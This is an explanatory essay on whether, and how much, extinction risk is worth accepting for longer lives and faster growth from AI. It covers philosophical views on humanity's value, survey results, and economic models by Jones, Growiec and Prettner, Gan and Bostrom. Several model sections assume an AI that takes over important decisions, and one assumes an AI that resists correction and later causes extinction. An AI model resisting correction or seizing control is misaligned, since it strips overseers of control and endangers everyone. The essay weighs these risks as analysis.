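Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any such extra value creates a problem. If all future lives were just barely not worth living, Fanciullo thinks extinction would be better, and expects Frick to agree. If they were all just barely worth living, survival would be better. We could get from the first future to the second by improving one life at a time. If humanity's survival has a value of its own, there should be a stage at which the bad lives still outweigh the good ones but survival is already better than extinction. The value of humanity would then compensate for a net amount of misery. Frick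 could say that humanity has this value only when the good lives outweigh the bad, but Fanciullo considers that restriction arbitrary and concludes that only the welfare of future people counts.

The conclusion seems too strong. Many people would accept a slight loss of overall welfare to save a great culture, and the loss at this stage could be tiny. The argument does show that a defender of humanity's final value must set some limit on how much welfare to give up for it, and a large enough gain in happiness could then justify some risk to humanity.

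Fanciullo makes the same objection to Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who argue that extinction would wrong earlier people by making pointless the grave sacrifices they made for later generations. This reason for survival does not clearly favour caution. Some of those people devoted their working lives to fighting disease, and they might have been as disappointed by their descendants refusing a cure for ageing as by extinction.

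### What the living need from their successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler considers how people's present lives would change if nobody were going to live after them. In his doomsday scenario, you will live as long as you otherwise would have, but you know an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. Cancer research, political reform and the writing of history would seem much less worthwhile. His other scenario comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been able to have a child for 25 years. No one dies early, but Scheffler expects people would become demoralised and lose interest even in many ordinary activities.

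People know that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and most carry on cheerfully. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Mark Johnston reports the surprising consequence that humanity's disappearance is a far greater threat to people's ability to value things than their own deaths are. In this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. If so, a technology that let everyone live a thousand years but left them without successors could spoil those longer lives.

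Nobody has tested Scheffler's prediction, and James's novel is uncertain evidence for it. Her characters hoard goods because there will be no younger generation to look after them in old age, so part of their despair is ordinary worry about themselves. Long lives would make people less dependent on successors, since a scientist with 1,000 years ahead of her might expect to find the cure herself. Johnston adds that if the value of each generation's projects depends on the next, the arrangement resembles a Ponzi scheme, because humanity is certain to have a last generation. Scheffler can avoid this problem by saying, as Handfield does, that a project needs to continue for a substantial time after one's death but not forever.

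James Lenman had earlier compared the dismay people feel at extinction to that of a couple who planned to have children and learn that they cannot. This is a misfortune for the last generation. But some generation must suffer it, and Lenman thinks that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when that happens. A critic could answer that everyone must die too, yet it matters a great deal whether a person dies at 20 or at 80. This analogy with death is imperfect, because the extra 60 years go to someone who already exists, while extra centuries of humanity go mostly to people who would otherwise never have existed.

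Handfield still finds a reason to delay extinction. Delay spares the people who would have been last, and it harms nobody else in the same way, since the new last generation would not otherwise have lived. Handfield therefore thinks that the strongest reasons against extinction belong to the people living near the end and depend on their attachments and projects.

For the gamble, this makes *h* moderate, since it cannot greatly exceed what the projects of people now alive are worth to them. Suppose a catastrophe would take the rest of their lives and also remove 10 units of value from what they had already done. On the scale where success is worth 40, the status quo 10 and the loss of their lives alone 0, catastrophe is worth −10, and the break-even risk falls from 75 to 60 percent. The break-even risk would fall even if the catastrophe came without warning, provided that the value of people's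 projects depends on there being a future and not merely on their believing in one.

### A loss to no one?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), denies that extinction as such wrongs anyone. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. People who die early, suffer pain or live in dread of the end could reject a principle that allowed others to cause extinction. People who never exist cannot, because they have no point of view, and the loss of civilisation does not in itself give anyone a complaint. If everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, Finneron-Burns would find nothing wrong.

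Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that possible people may have claims to exist. They draw on Parfit, who argued that causing someone to exist can be good for that person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. A dying man can judge that his remaining weeks are worth living without comparing them to what being dead is like, and Parfit thought people could judge whole lives in the same way. This makes it plausible that existence can be a benefit, but it is harder to see how a person who never exists could be wronged by missing it. If such people did have claims, every couple who stopped at two children would be denying some of them. Beard and Kaczmarek can partly answer this objection by treating these claims as weaker than those of people who already exist.

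Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, sorts all these positions by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, such as Finneron-Burns's, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is an additional loss, whether of happiness, achievement or humanity itself. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement. Scheffler and Lenman are harder to place, because the loss they describe falls on people living before extinction but depends on no one living after it.

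The table shows how much the disagreement matters for the gamble. None of these philosophers gives a value for *h*, so the figures are only illustrative. They use the scale on which ordinary lives are worth 10 and long, happy ones 40.

| What extinction destroys besides present lives | Value of *h* | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equivalence views) | 0 | 75% |
| The point of present people's projects (Scheffler, Lenman) | 10 | 60% |
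| Something valuable for its own sake (Frick) | 20 to 260 | 50% to 10% |
| The happiness of all later people (total view) | 990 | 3% |
| A future that is bad on balance (pro-extinctionists) | −5 | 86% |

The last row needs a qualification. David Benatar believes that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people. Others reach a similar conclusion because of what humans do to animals. If they rated the future below −10 on this scale, the gamble would be worth taking by this arithmetic, whatever the risk. But Benatar accepts extinction only if people stop having children, not if they are killed. Most pro-extinctionists would likewise object to the gamble, because its catastrophe kills billions of people who want to live.

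### How the public answers Parfit's question

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and he was right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 257 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. The 213 participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst were then asked which difference was greater "in terms of badness": the one between no catastrophe and the 80 percent catastrophe, or the one between the two catastrophes. Only 23 percent chose the second. The researchers describe these participants as finding extinction uniquely bad.

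Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized 80 or 100 percent of people but killed nobody. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, while extinction would leave none. In the last, humanity would, if it survived, live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The percentages are of those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

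| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Among 196 students at Oxford, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37 percent on the original question to 77 percent on the utopian one. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad even without the promise of utopia, and 95 percent did so with it.

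Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the long term. That explains part of the result, though the American increase for sterilisation was too small to be statistically significant. But half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder, perhaps because they had thought about the future and decided that the deaths mattered more. The utopian version had the largest effect, but it both described a happy future and told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it is unclear whether they regretted losing the happiness or the culture.

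If technology could one day create a utopia, extinction before then would mean losing that future as well as the present world. The promise of utopia is therefore partly a reason to avoid risking extinction, unless taking that risk is the only way to reach utopia.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. In two American samples, 69 and 66 percent said yes, as did 70 percent of 143 people in China. Between 6 and 10 percent in each sample thought it would be good. When 185 Americans rated possible reasons for thinking extinction bad, they gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Another 251 ranked eight priorities for society, and on average preventing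 extinction came sixth, behind health care and law and order but ahead of better transport. These surveys did not repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 percent, and apparently nobody outside the original team has.

### Would greatly altered descendants count as survivors?

All these accounts need some idea of what has to survive. Radical life extension alone raises no difficulty, because a person who does not age is still a human being. But the same technologies might redesign people's moods and minds until little of the original remained. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human bodies in which billions of minds run on computers. These minds descend from scans of human beings and still think and feel much as people do now. The species has died out biologically, but many people would hesitate to call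 this extinction.

Mogensen thinks that whether very alien descendants would count as humanity's survival depends on why survival matters. Someone who wants to preserve an existing thing of value, as Frick does, will look for descendants who resemble present people in body and mind, and may not count very alien ones. Someone who mainly hopes that good values will govern the future could accept descendants of any form, provided that they became alien for the right reasons. For a defender of the total view, resemblance does not matter so long as the new beings are happy. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), doubts that most people use the word to mean simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, which exists independently of its members. Such a body could admit new sorts of members, but it could also lose its character while its membership grew.

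In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, by which he means raising important human abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. He holds that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for another. Human friendship, sport and love suit beings with human limits, and people who became vastly more intelligent might lose what gave their lives meaning, even if they were delighted with the result. He also warns that a digital copy of a brain might not be conscious. If so, anyone who moved into a computer would die, and there would be nobody in the future Mogensen describes.

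The first of these arguments has the same problem as Williams's, since growing up also changes what people love, and few adults wish they had stayed six years old. Whether someone still cares about friends and music also seems to matter far more than whether biologists classify them as human. Besides, Agar's claim concerns what is good for the people who are altered. Distant descendants need not share present tastes to be worthy successors, any more than people today need to share the tastes of ancient Egyptians. The warning about consciousness is harder to answer, because copies could behave exactly like contented people whether or not they felt anything.

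Whether the long-lived people would still count as human changes the calculation, because success might itself end humanity. For someone who sets *h* at 20, if the long-lived people count as human, success is worth 60, the status quo is worth 30, and the break-even risk is 50 percent. If they do not count, success is worth 40 and the break-even risk drops to 25 percent. In that case, if the same person set *h* above 30, they should refuse the technology even if it were certain to work.

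## How much extinction risk would greater wealth and longer lives justify?

Economists can replace the illustrative 10 and 40 units in the earlier examples with figures from ordinary life, because people show how much they value survival when they pay extra for a safer car or ask for higher wages in a dangerous job. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used such figures to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives. His example is AI, but the equations would fit any technology with the same promise and danger.

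### The price of a year of life

US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure, which economists call the value of a statistical life, is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not on a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

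Jones takes a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. Ten million dollars over 40 years is $250,000 a year, while average consumption per person is around $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six times what a person consumes in it. The ratio is well above one because people would pay far more for food and shelter than these cost them, while the last thousand dollars they spend in a year adds little. In symbols, the ratio is

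*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year lived at consumption *c*, on a scale where being dead counts as zero, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by *u*′(*c*) converts utility into money, and dividing by *c* turns the result into a multiple of a year's consumption.

### When to switch the technology off

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and brings a chance *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of having survived is e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Expected utility is then proportional to

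e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

One more year of use brings growth of *g* and a chance *δ* of losing life worth *v*(*c*). It is worth having as long as *δ* × *v*(*c*) is smaller than *g*, so the society should stop at the level of consumption *c*\* where

*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*.

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the gain and the loss equally, so they drop out.

Suppose that utility rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six times that, then *u*(*c*) = 6 + log *c*, and *v*(*c*) is the same. Suppose also that the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk each year, so that *g*/*δ* is 10. In the first year, the expected loss is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and the gain is 10 percent, so the society should go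 ahead. It should stop when *v*(*c*) reaches 10, which happens when log *c* is 4 and consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

The society should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones calls this surprising in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Stopping at once gives a utility of 6, while forty years of use give a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of 0, for an average of 6.7. Despite the 55-fold increase, expected utility rises by only 12 percent, which is enough under this rule to justify a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

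If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent and the gain is only 10 percent, so the society should never start. Jones says that both risk figures are made up and that the real uncertainty surely covers both. The value of life matters just as much. In a later paper he used a newer figure for average consumption, $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption instead of six. With that figure, a society facing the 2 percent risk should run the AI for about five years and accept a total risk of roughly 10 percent.

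### Why riches run out of value

Economists use a family of utility functions that differ in their curvature, γ, which is 1 for the logarithm. At γ = 2, the function that also makes a year of life worth six times today's consumption is *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. The two functions are equal at today's consumption (*c* = 1) and diverge as consumption grows.

| Consumption | Utility at γ = 1 | Utility at γ = 2 |
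|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7 |

At γ = 2, utility is bounded, so no amount of money can make a year of life more than one-sixth better than it is now. The value of life relative to consumption becomes 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent above today's. With the 1 percent annual risk, the society should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2 percent.

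The same formula implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and should accept up to 4 percent risk a year for 10 percent growth. Someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. In the SIEPR article, Jones expects that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to accept the risk.

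In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider curvature values from 0.7 to 2 and regard 1.5 as realistic for individuals. At 1.5, the simple model gives about eight years of use and an accepted risk of 8 percent. But economists estimate curvature from choices such as how much people work and save. None of those choices was between a normal income and an unlimited one, so the existence of a ceiling is an extrapolation.

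New products may also raise the ceiling on how much wealth can improve a life. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it did a thousand years ago, because it can buy medicines and electronics that didn't exist then. If new products do raise the ceiling, growth is worth more than the bounded function implies.

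Happiness enters Jones's models only through consumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that a social goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves open much of what would make life good. This gap matters for proposals such as Pearce's, which would raise people's mood directly rather than by increasing their consumption.

### What halving the death rate adds

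Jones's richer model is close to the test with *S* and *B*. A society decides once whether to adopt an AI that has probability *δ* of killing everyone immediately. Jones later called this choice the "Oppenheimer question" in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. The AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. Separately from the risk of dying, the model gives each year 1 percent less weight than the year before.

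Jones obtains these break-even risks:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If the utility function's curvature is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility and would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, so he prefers higher curvatures.

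At γ = 2, infinite consumption can raise utility from 6 to at most 7, so it would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if living standards would otherwise stay frozen at today's level. But ordinary growth would also eventually bring people near that ceiling. At Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth supplies half of the gain, which halves the justified risk to the 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year raises utility almost as much as infinite consumption does, so it justifies a risk only somewhat lower, the 4.9 percent.

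Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. Without AI, mortality and discounting together reduce the weight of the future by 2 percent a year, which makes it worth 50 full years. If the death rate halves, the combined rate falls to 1.5 percent and the future is worth about 67 years. The break-even risk for longer life alone is therefore one minus 50/67, or 25 percent. Adding ordinary 2 percent growth raises it to about 26 percent at γ = 2, so nearly all of the 29 percent in the table comes from longer life. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Only a person's total chance of dying matters, whether from cancer or in a catastrophe.

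The discount rate also limits how much risk longer lives can justify. If people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, as in Bostrom's example of 1,400 more years, the break-even risk at γ = 2 with fast growth would be just under 50 percent. Abolishing death would raise it only to 53 percent, because a discount rate of 1 percent a year gives almost no weight to distant centuries.

All these figures assume that more money is worth hardly anything to someone who is already rich, while a 150th year of life is worth as much as a 40th, apart from discounting. Old hospital patients are reluctant to trade away time, which gives some support for the assumption about longer life up to the age of 80 or 90. For someone who holds the full cup view, however, a life expectancy of 200 adds little beyond preventing early deaths, and the acceptable risk falls back towards 4.9 percent.

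### Why patience can push the cutoff above 90 percent

If the AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the future accept less risk of losing it. Jones lowers the discount rate so that mortality and discounting together reduce the weight of the future by 0.55 percent a year instead of 2. The break-even risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. It approaches zero as the combined rate does, because the value of the future at risk keeps growing while the gain from consumption remains bounded.

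If the AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses, and the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate by half a percentage point, to 0.05 percent. The future is worth 1 divided by that rate, so its value rises from about 180 years to 2,000. A 90 percent risk of losing the smaller future is then acceptable for a chance of the larger one.

Much of this increase comes from there being more people rather than from each person living longer. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and assumes births are proportional to the population, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster or shrink more slowly. If the planner does not discount later years, the 91 percent figure is based on comparing a population that shrinks by 0.55 percent a year with one that shrinks by 0.05 percent. The baseline figures do not depend on counting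 more people, because the same equation also describes one person who discounts their own future by 1 percent a year and ignores everyone else.

Jones gives another example to show that the acceptable risk can be enormous even without a growing population. If the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and lives lengthen from 100 to 200 years, a society maximising total utility should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This is well below 91 percent, so the assumption about births affects how much risk is justified.

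In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) argues that an AI that doubled lifespans could also change birth rates. In Jones's equation, the acceptable extinction risk rises linearly with population growth, until even near-certain extinction seems worthwhile. harsimony tried versions in which each extra person, like each extra dollar, adds less value than the last. If population growth doubled from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk was 52 percent when every extra person counted fully, 36 percent when population counted logarithmically, and 8 percent when the value of extra people fell even faster, compared with 30 percent in Jones's original model. Whether a larger population is better, and whether anyone should discount later lives, are ethical questions that can't be settled with these equations.

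### A tenth of the people or a tenth of a chance

Jones points out that the models treat the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. He concedes that many people do not regard the two as equal and that their view could lower the cutoffs.

The models leave out Parfit's point that humanity can recover from the first loss but not from the second. Growiec and Prettner argue that because births can make up for the deaths of individuals, natural selection should make people more averse to a danger that everyone shares. That may explain this aversion, but it does not show that the aversion is right. The better reason for following it is the worth of humanity's continuation, *h* in the earlier examples.

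The value of humanity's continuation, *h*, is easy to add to Jones's figures if they count only people now alive. At γ = 2, with fast growth and mortality cut in half, the break-even risk is 29 percent without *h*. It falls to 17 percent if *h* equals the value of everything the status quo offers people now alive, and to below 4 percent if *h* is ten times that. The value of a statistical life cannot be used to estimate *h*, because it measures what people pay to protect themselves.

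*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different doubt about this kind of work, which assumes that a superintelligence with aims unlike ours would harm humans. If that assumption is wrong, the actual risk is lower, but the risk people ought to accept is unchanged.

### The alternative is neither static nor safe

In the simple model, growth ends when people stop using the AI, which makes stopping look worse than it would be. Houlden reran the calculation with 2 percent growth in the years without AI. For nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent annual risk, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15, which reduced the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. In another case, the change made it best not to use the AI at all.

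Jones's models also leave out any risk of extinction from refusing AI, and including it would strengthen the case for going ahead. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that where dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because societies spend less time at each dangerous stage and sooner become rich enough to give up more consumption for safety. According to the abstract of a later version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may be high. Below that rate, slowing down makes a society both poorer and less safe.

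This works for dangers that build up while a society stands still, such as living with engineered pathogens before anyone has good defences against them. It works less well for a danger created by the next advance, since reaching that advance sooner does not make it safer. The effect also depends on how large the existing dangers are. Toby Ord estimated the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. If that risk would otherwise continue for ever and a successful AI removed it completely, the break-even risk at γ = 2 with fast growth would rise from 4.9 to about 6.5 percent. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other risks, but consider the danger from uncontrolled AI several orders of magnitude greater.

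### Why another model gives 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions, and growth may reach 30 percent. People then become immensely rich if the AI's aims match human welfare, but everyone dies if they do not. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the risk a planner would tolerate depends on curvature even more than in Jones's work. The planner would accept any risk short of certainty at γ = 0.7, but only about 45 percent at 1, 0.28 percent at 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at 2.

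The two lowest figures result more from how utility is scaled than from its curvature. Jones bases the value of being alive on what people pay to avoid death, whereas Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility to a life at bare subsistence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At γ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would have to value one year of life at about $17 million. Using Jones's figure in the same equation raises the tolerated risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe therefore does not follow from realistic curvature alone.

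Growiec and Prettner's paper is more useful on timing. Jones assumes that anyone who survives the introduction of AI is safe from it. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that begins with good aims but resists correction when circumstances change, and so causes extinction decades later. At γ = 1.5, their planner would accept even certain extinction if it came no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. With Jones's value of life, the figure would be about 63 years. Neither figure is much of a guide to the worth of humanity, because at 3 percent discounting a year two centuries away has about a four-hundredth of the weight of the present one. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with consumption, their planner refuses the AI altogether at γ = 1.5.

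They also calculate how much people should pay for safety if AI development cannot be stopped. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner in their model would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption in an economy growing by 30 percent a year increases eightfold in about seven years. People left with an eighth of their consumption would in effect reach each level of wealth about seven years later.

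### Lowering the risk before taking it

Comparing only immediate adoption with permanent rejection leaves out the option of making a technology safer first. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can be reduced no further, and then apply his cutoffs. Houlden tested a six-month pause that would cut the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI growth of 30 percent. The pause raised expected welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. He also looked for the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in that code. In the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in more cases.

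*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will be built and considers only the cost of protection. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's average income in the United States. This argument does not depend on concern for future generations. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

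Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Money could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the United States should then spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also valued one future generation, the best amount would be 29.5 percent of output. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, although it was zero in a third of them.

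These numbers fail a simple check. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, spending 15.8 percent of that for ten years comes to about $88,000, but removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the same equation gives 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent and zero for a risk of 1 percent. The $100,000 figure is unaffected, so heavy spending can still be justified if the danger is large or the spending reduces risk more than in this example.

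There is also no single planner who could decide whether to take that risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race to build general AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies what a regulator could achieve by changing the order of the work. In his scenario, which relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, its capacity continues to grow, so it can later follow the original development path with a smaller share of that capacity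 and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet its limits on danger and delay, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services, and no stage of development comes more than a year late.

Gan does not convert the risk and the lost services into a common unit, but Jones's table allows a rough comparison if loss of control would be as bad as extinction. A risk of 75 percent exceeds every cutoff in the table except those for infinite consumption with nearly logarithmic utility. At curvatures of 2 and 3, a risk of 8 percent is still more than greater wealth alone would justify, but well below what a doubling of lifespan would justify.

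## Should people alive today accept the risk, and when?

People who think a technology is too dangerous today could accept the risk later, once research has made it safer, though some of them would die waiting. Bostrom tries to work out the best time in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026 and the source of the figures of 40 and 1,400 years in earlier examples. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to another paper, which he says he may not write.

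### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Opponents of superintelligence have compared building it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks losing decades of life when they could safely refuse to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation could kill them immediately, but if it succeeds, they gain many years in better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die first.

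The paper is partly an answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on research towards superintelligence and called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within decades.

The surgery comparison, like the Extropy Institute's phrase "serial extinction", is true of each person but not of the species, because everyone would undergo this operation at once. Someone who takes a person-affecting view, and so cares only about people now alive, can ignore that difference, but the comparison is then only as sound as that view.

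### What the 97 percent figure means

The break-even risk of 97 percent comes from comparing the 1,400 years people could expect to live after a successful launch with the 40 they have left now. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if those 60 years were twice as good as present ones, and to 93 percent if they were ten times as good.

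Bostrom does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI, he told a critic that it could be highly misleading to put it that way. He meant the calculation only to show that launching would raise life expectancy, because some opponents of AI say or imply the opposite. He chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily for that purpose. But readers could easily misread the paper, because the tables with these figures are headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

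The critic had started from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. By that measure, a technology certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life is no worse than one with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody. The critic thought most people would find the first technology horrible, and that the second is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Both answers are reasonable, but both rely on considerations other than life expectancy.

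The averages also assume that every survivor gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the break-even risk would be the same 77 percent as for a person with a one-in-ten chance of enjoying the extra years, but nine people in ten would have taken that risk without benefiting.

### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant hazard rate *m*₀ before the launch and a much lower one, *m*₁, after a successful launch. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 per year and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which give life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. In his model, *P* is the risk that a launch now would kill everyone, and safety research reduces that risk at a rate *λ*.

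Waiting a little longer has three effects on a person who is still alive, given here per year of waiting:

- They live through that year, which is a gain of 1 year.
- They may die of ordinary causes before the launch and so lose their chance of a long life, at an expected cost of *m*₀ × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years.
- The launch becomes safer, which brings an expected gain of *λP*/*m*₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the cost. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and rearranging shows that this is true until *P* has fallen to

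(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*λ* + *m*₀).

If the risk is already lower than that, people should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, *λ* is 0.105, slightly more than 0.1 because the fall is continuous. The formula gives 0.0243/0.130, so people should launch when the risk reaches 19 percent, after 9.4 years. In the model a fifth of them die during the wait, but life expectancy still rises from 700 years to about 910. If the risk falls by half each year, they should launch after 3.9 years, at a risk of 3.4 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, because the starting risk is already below the threshold of 69 percent.

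| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
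| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waiting times match those in Bostrom's table, except the one for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. He printed 14.3 years, but a LessWrong reader who had reprogrammed the model pointed out that the answer should be 31.4.

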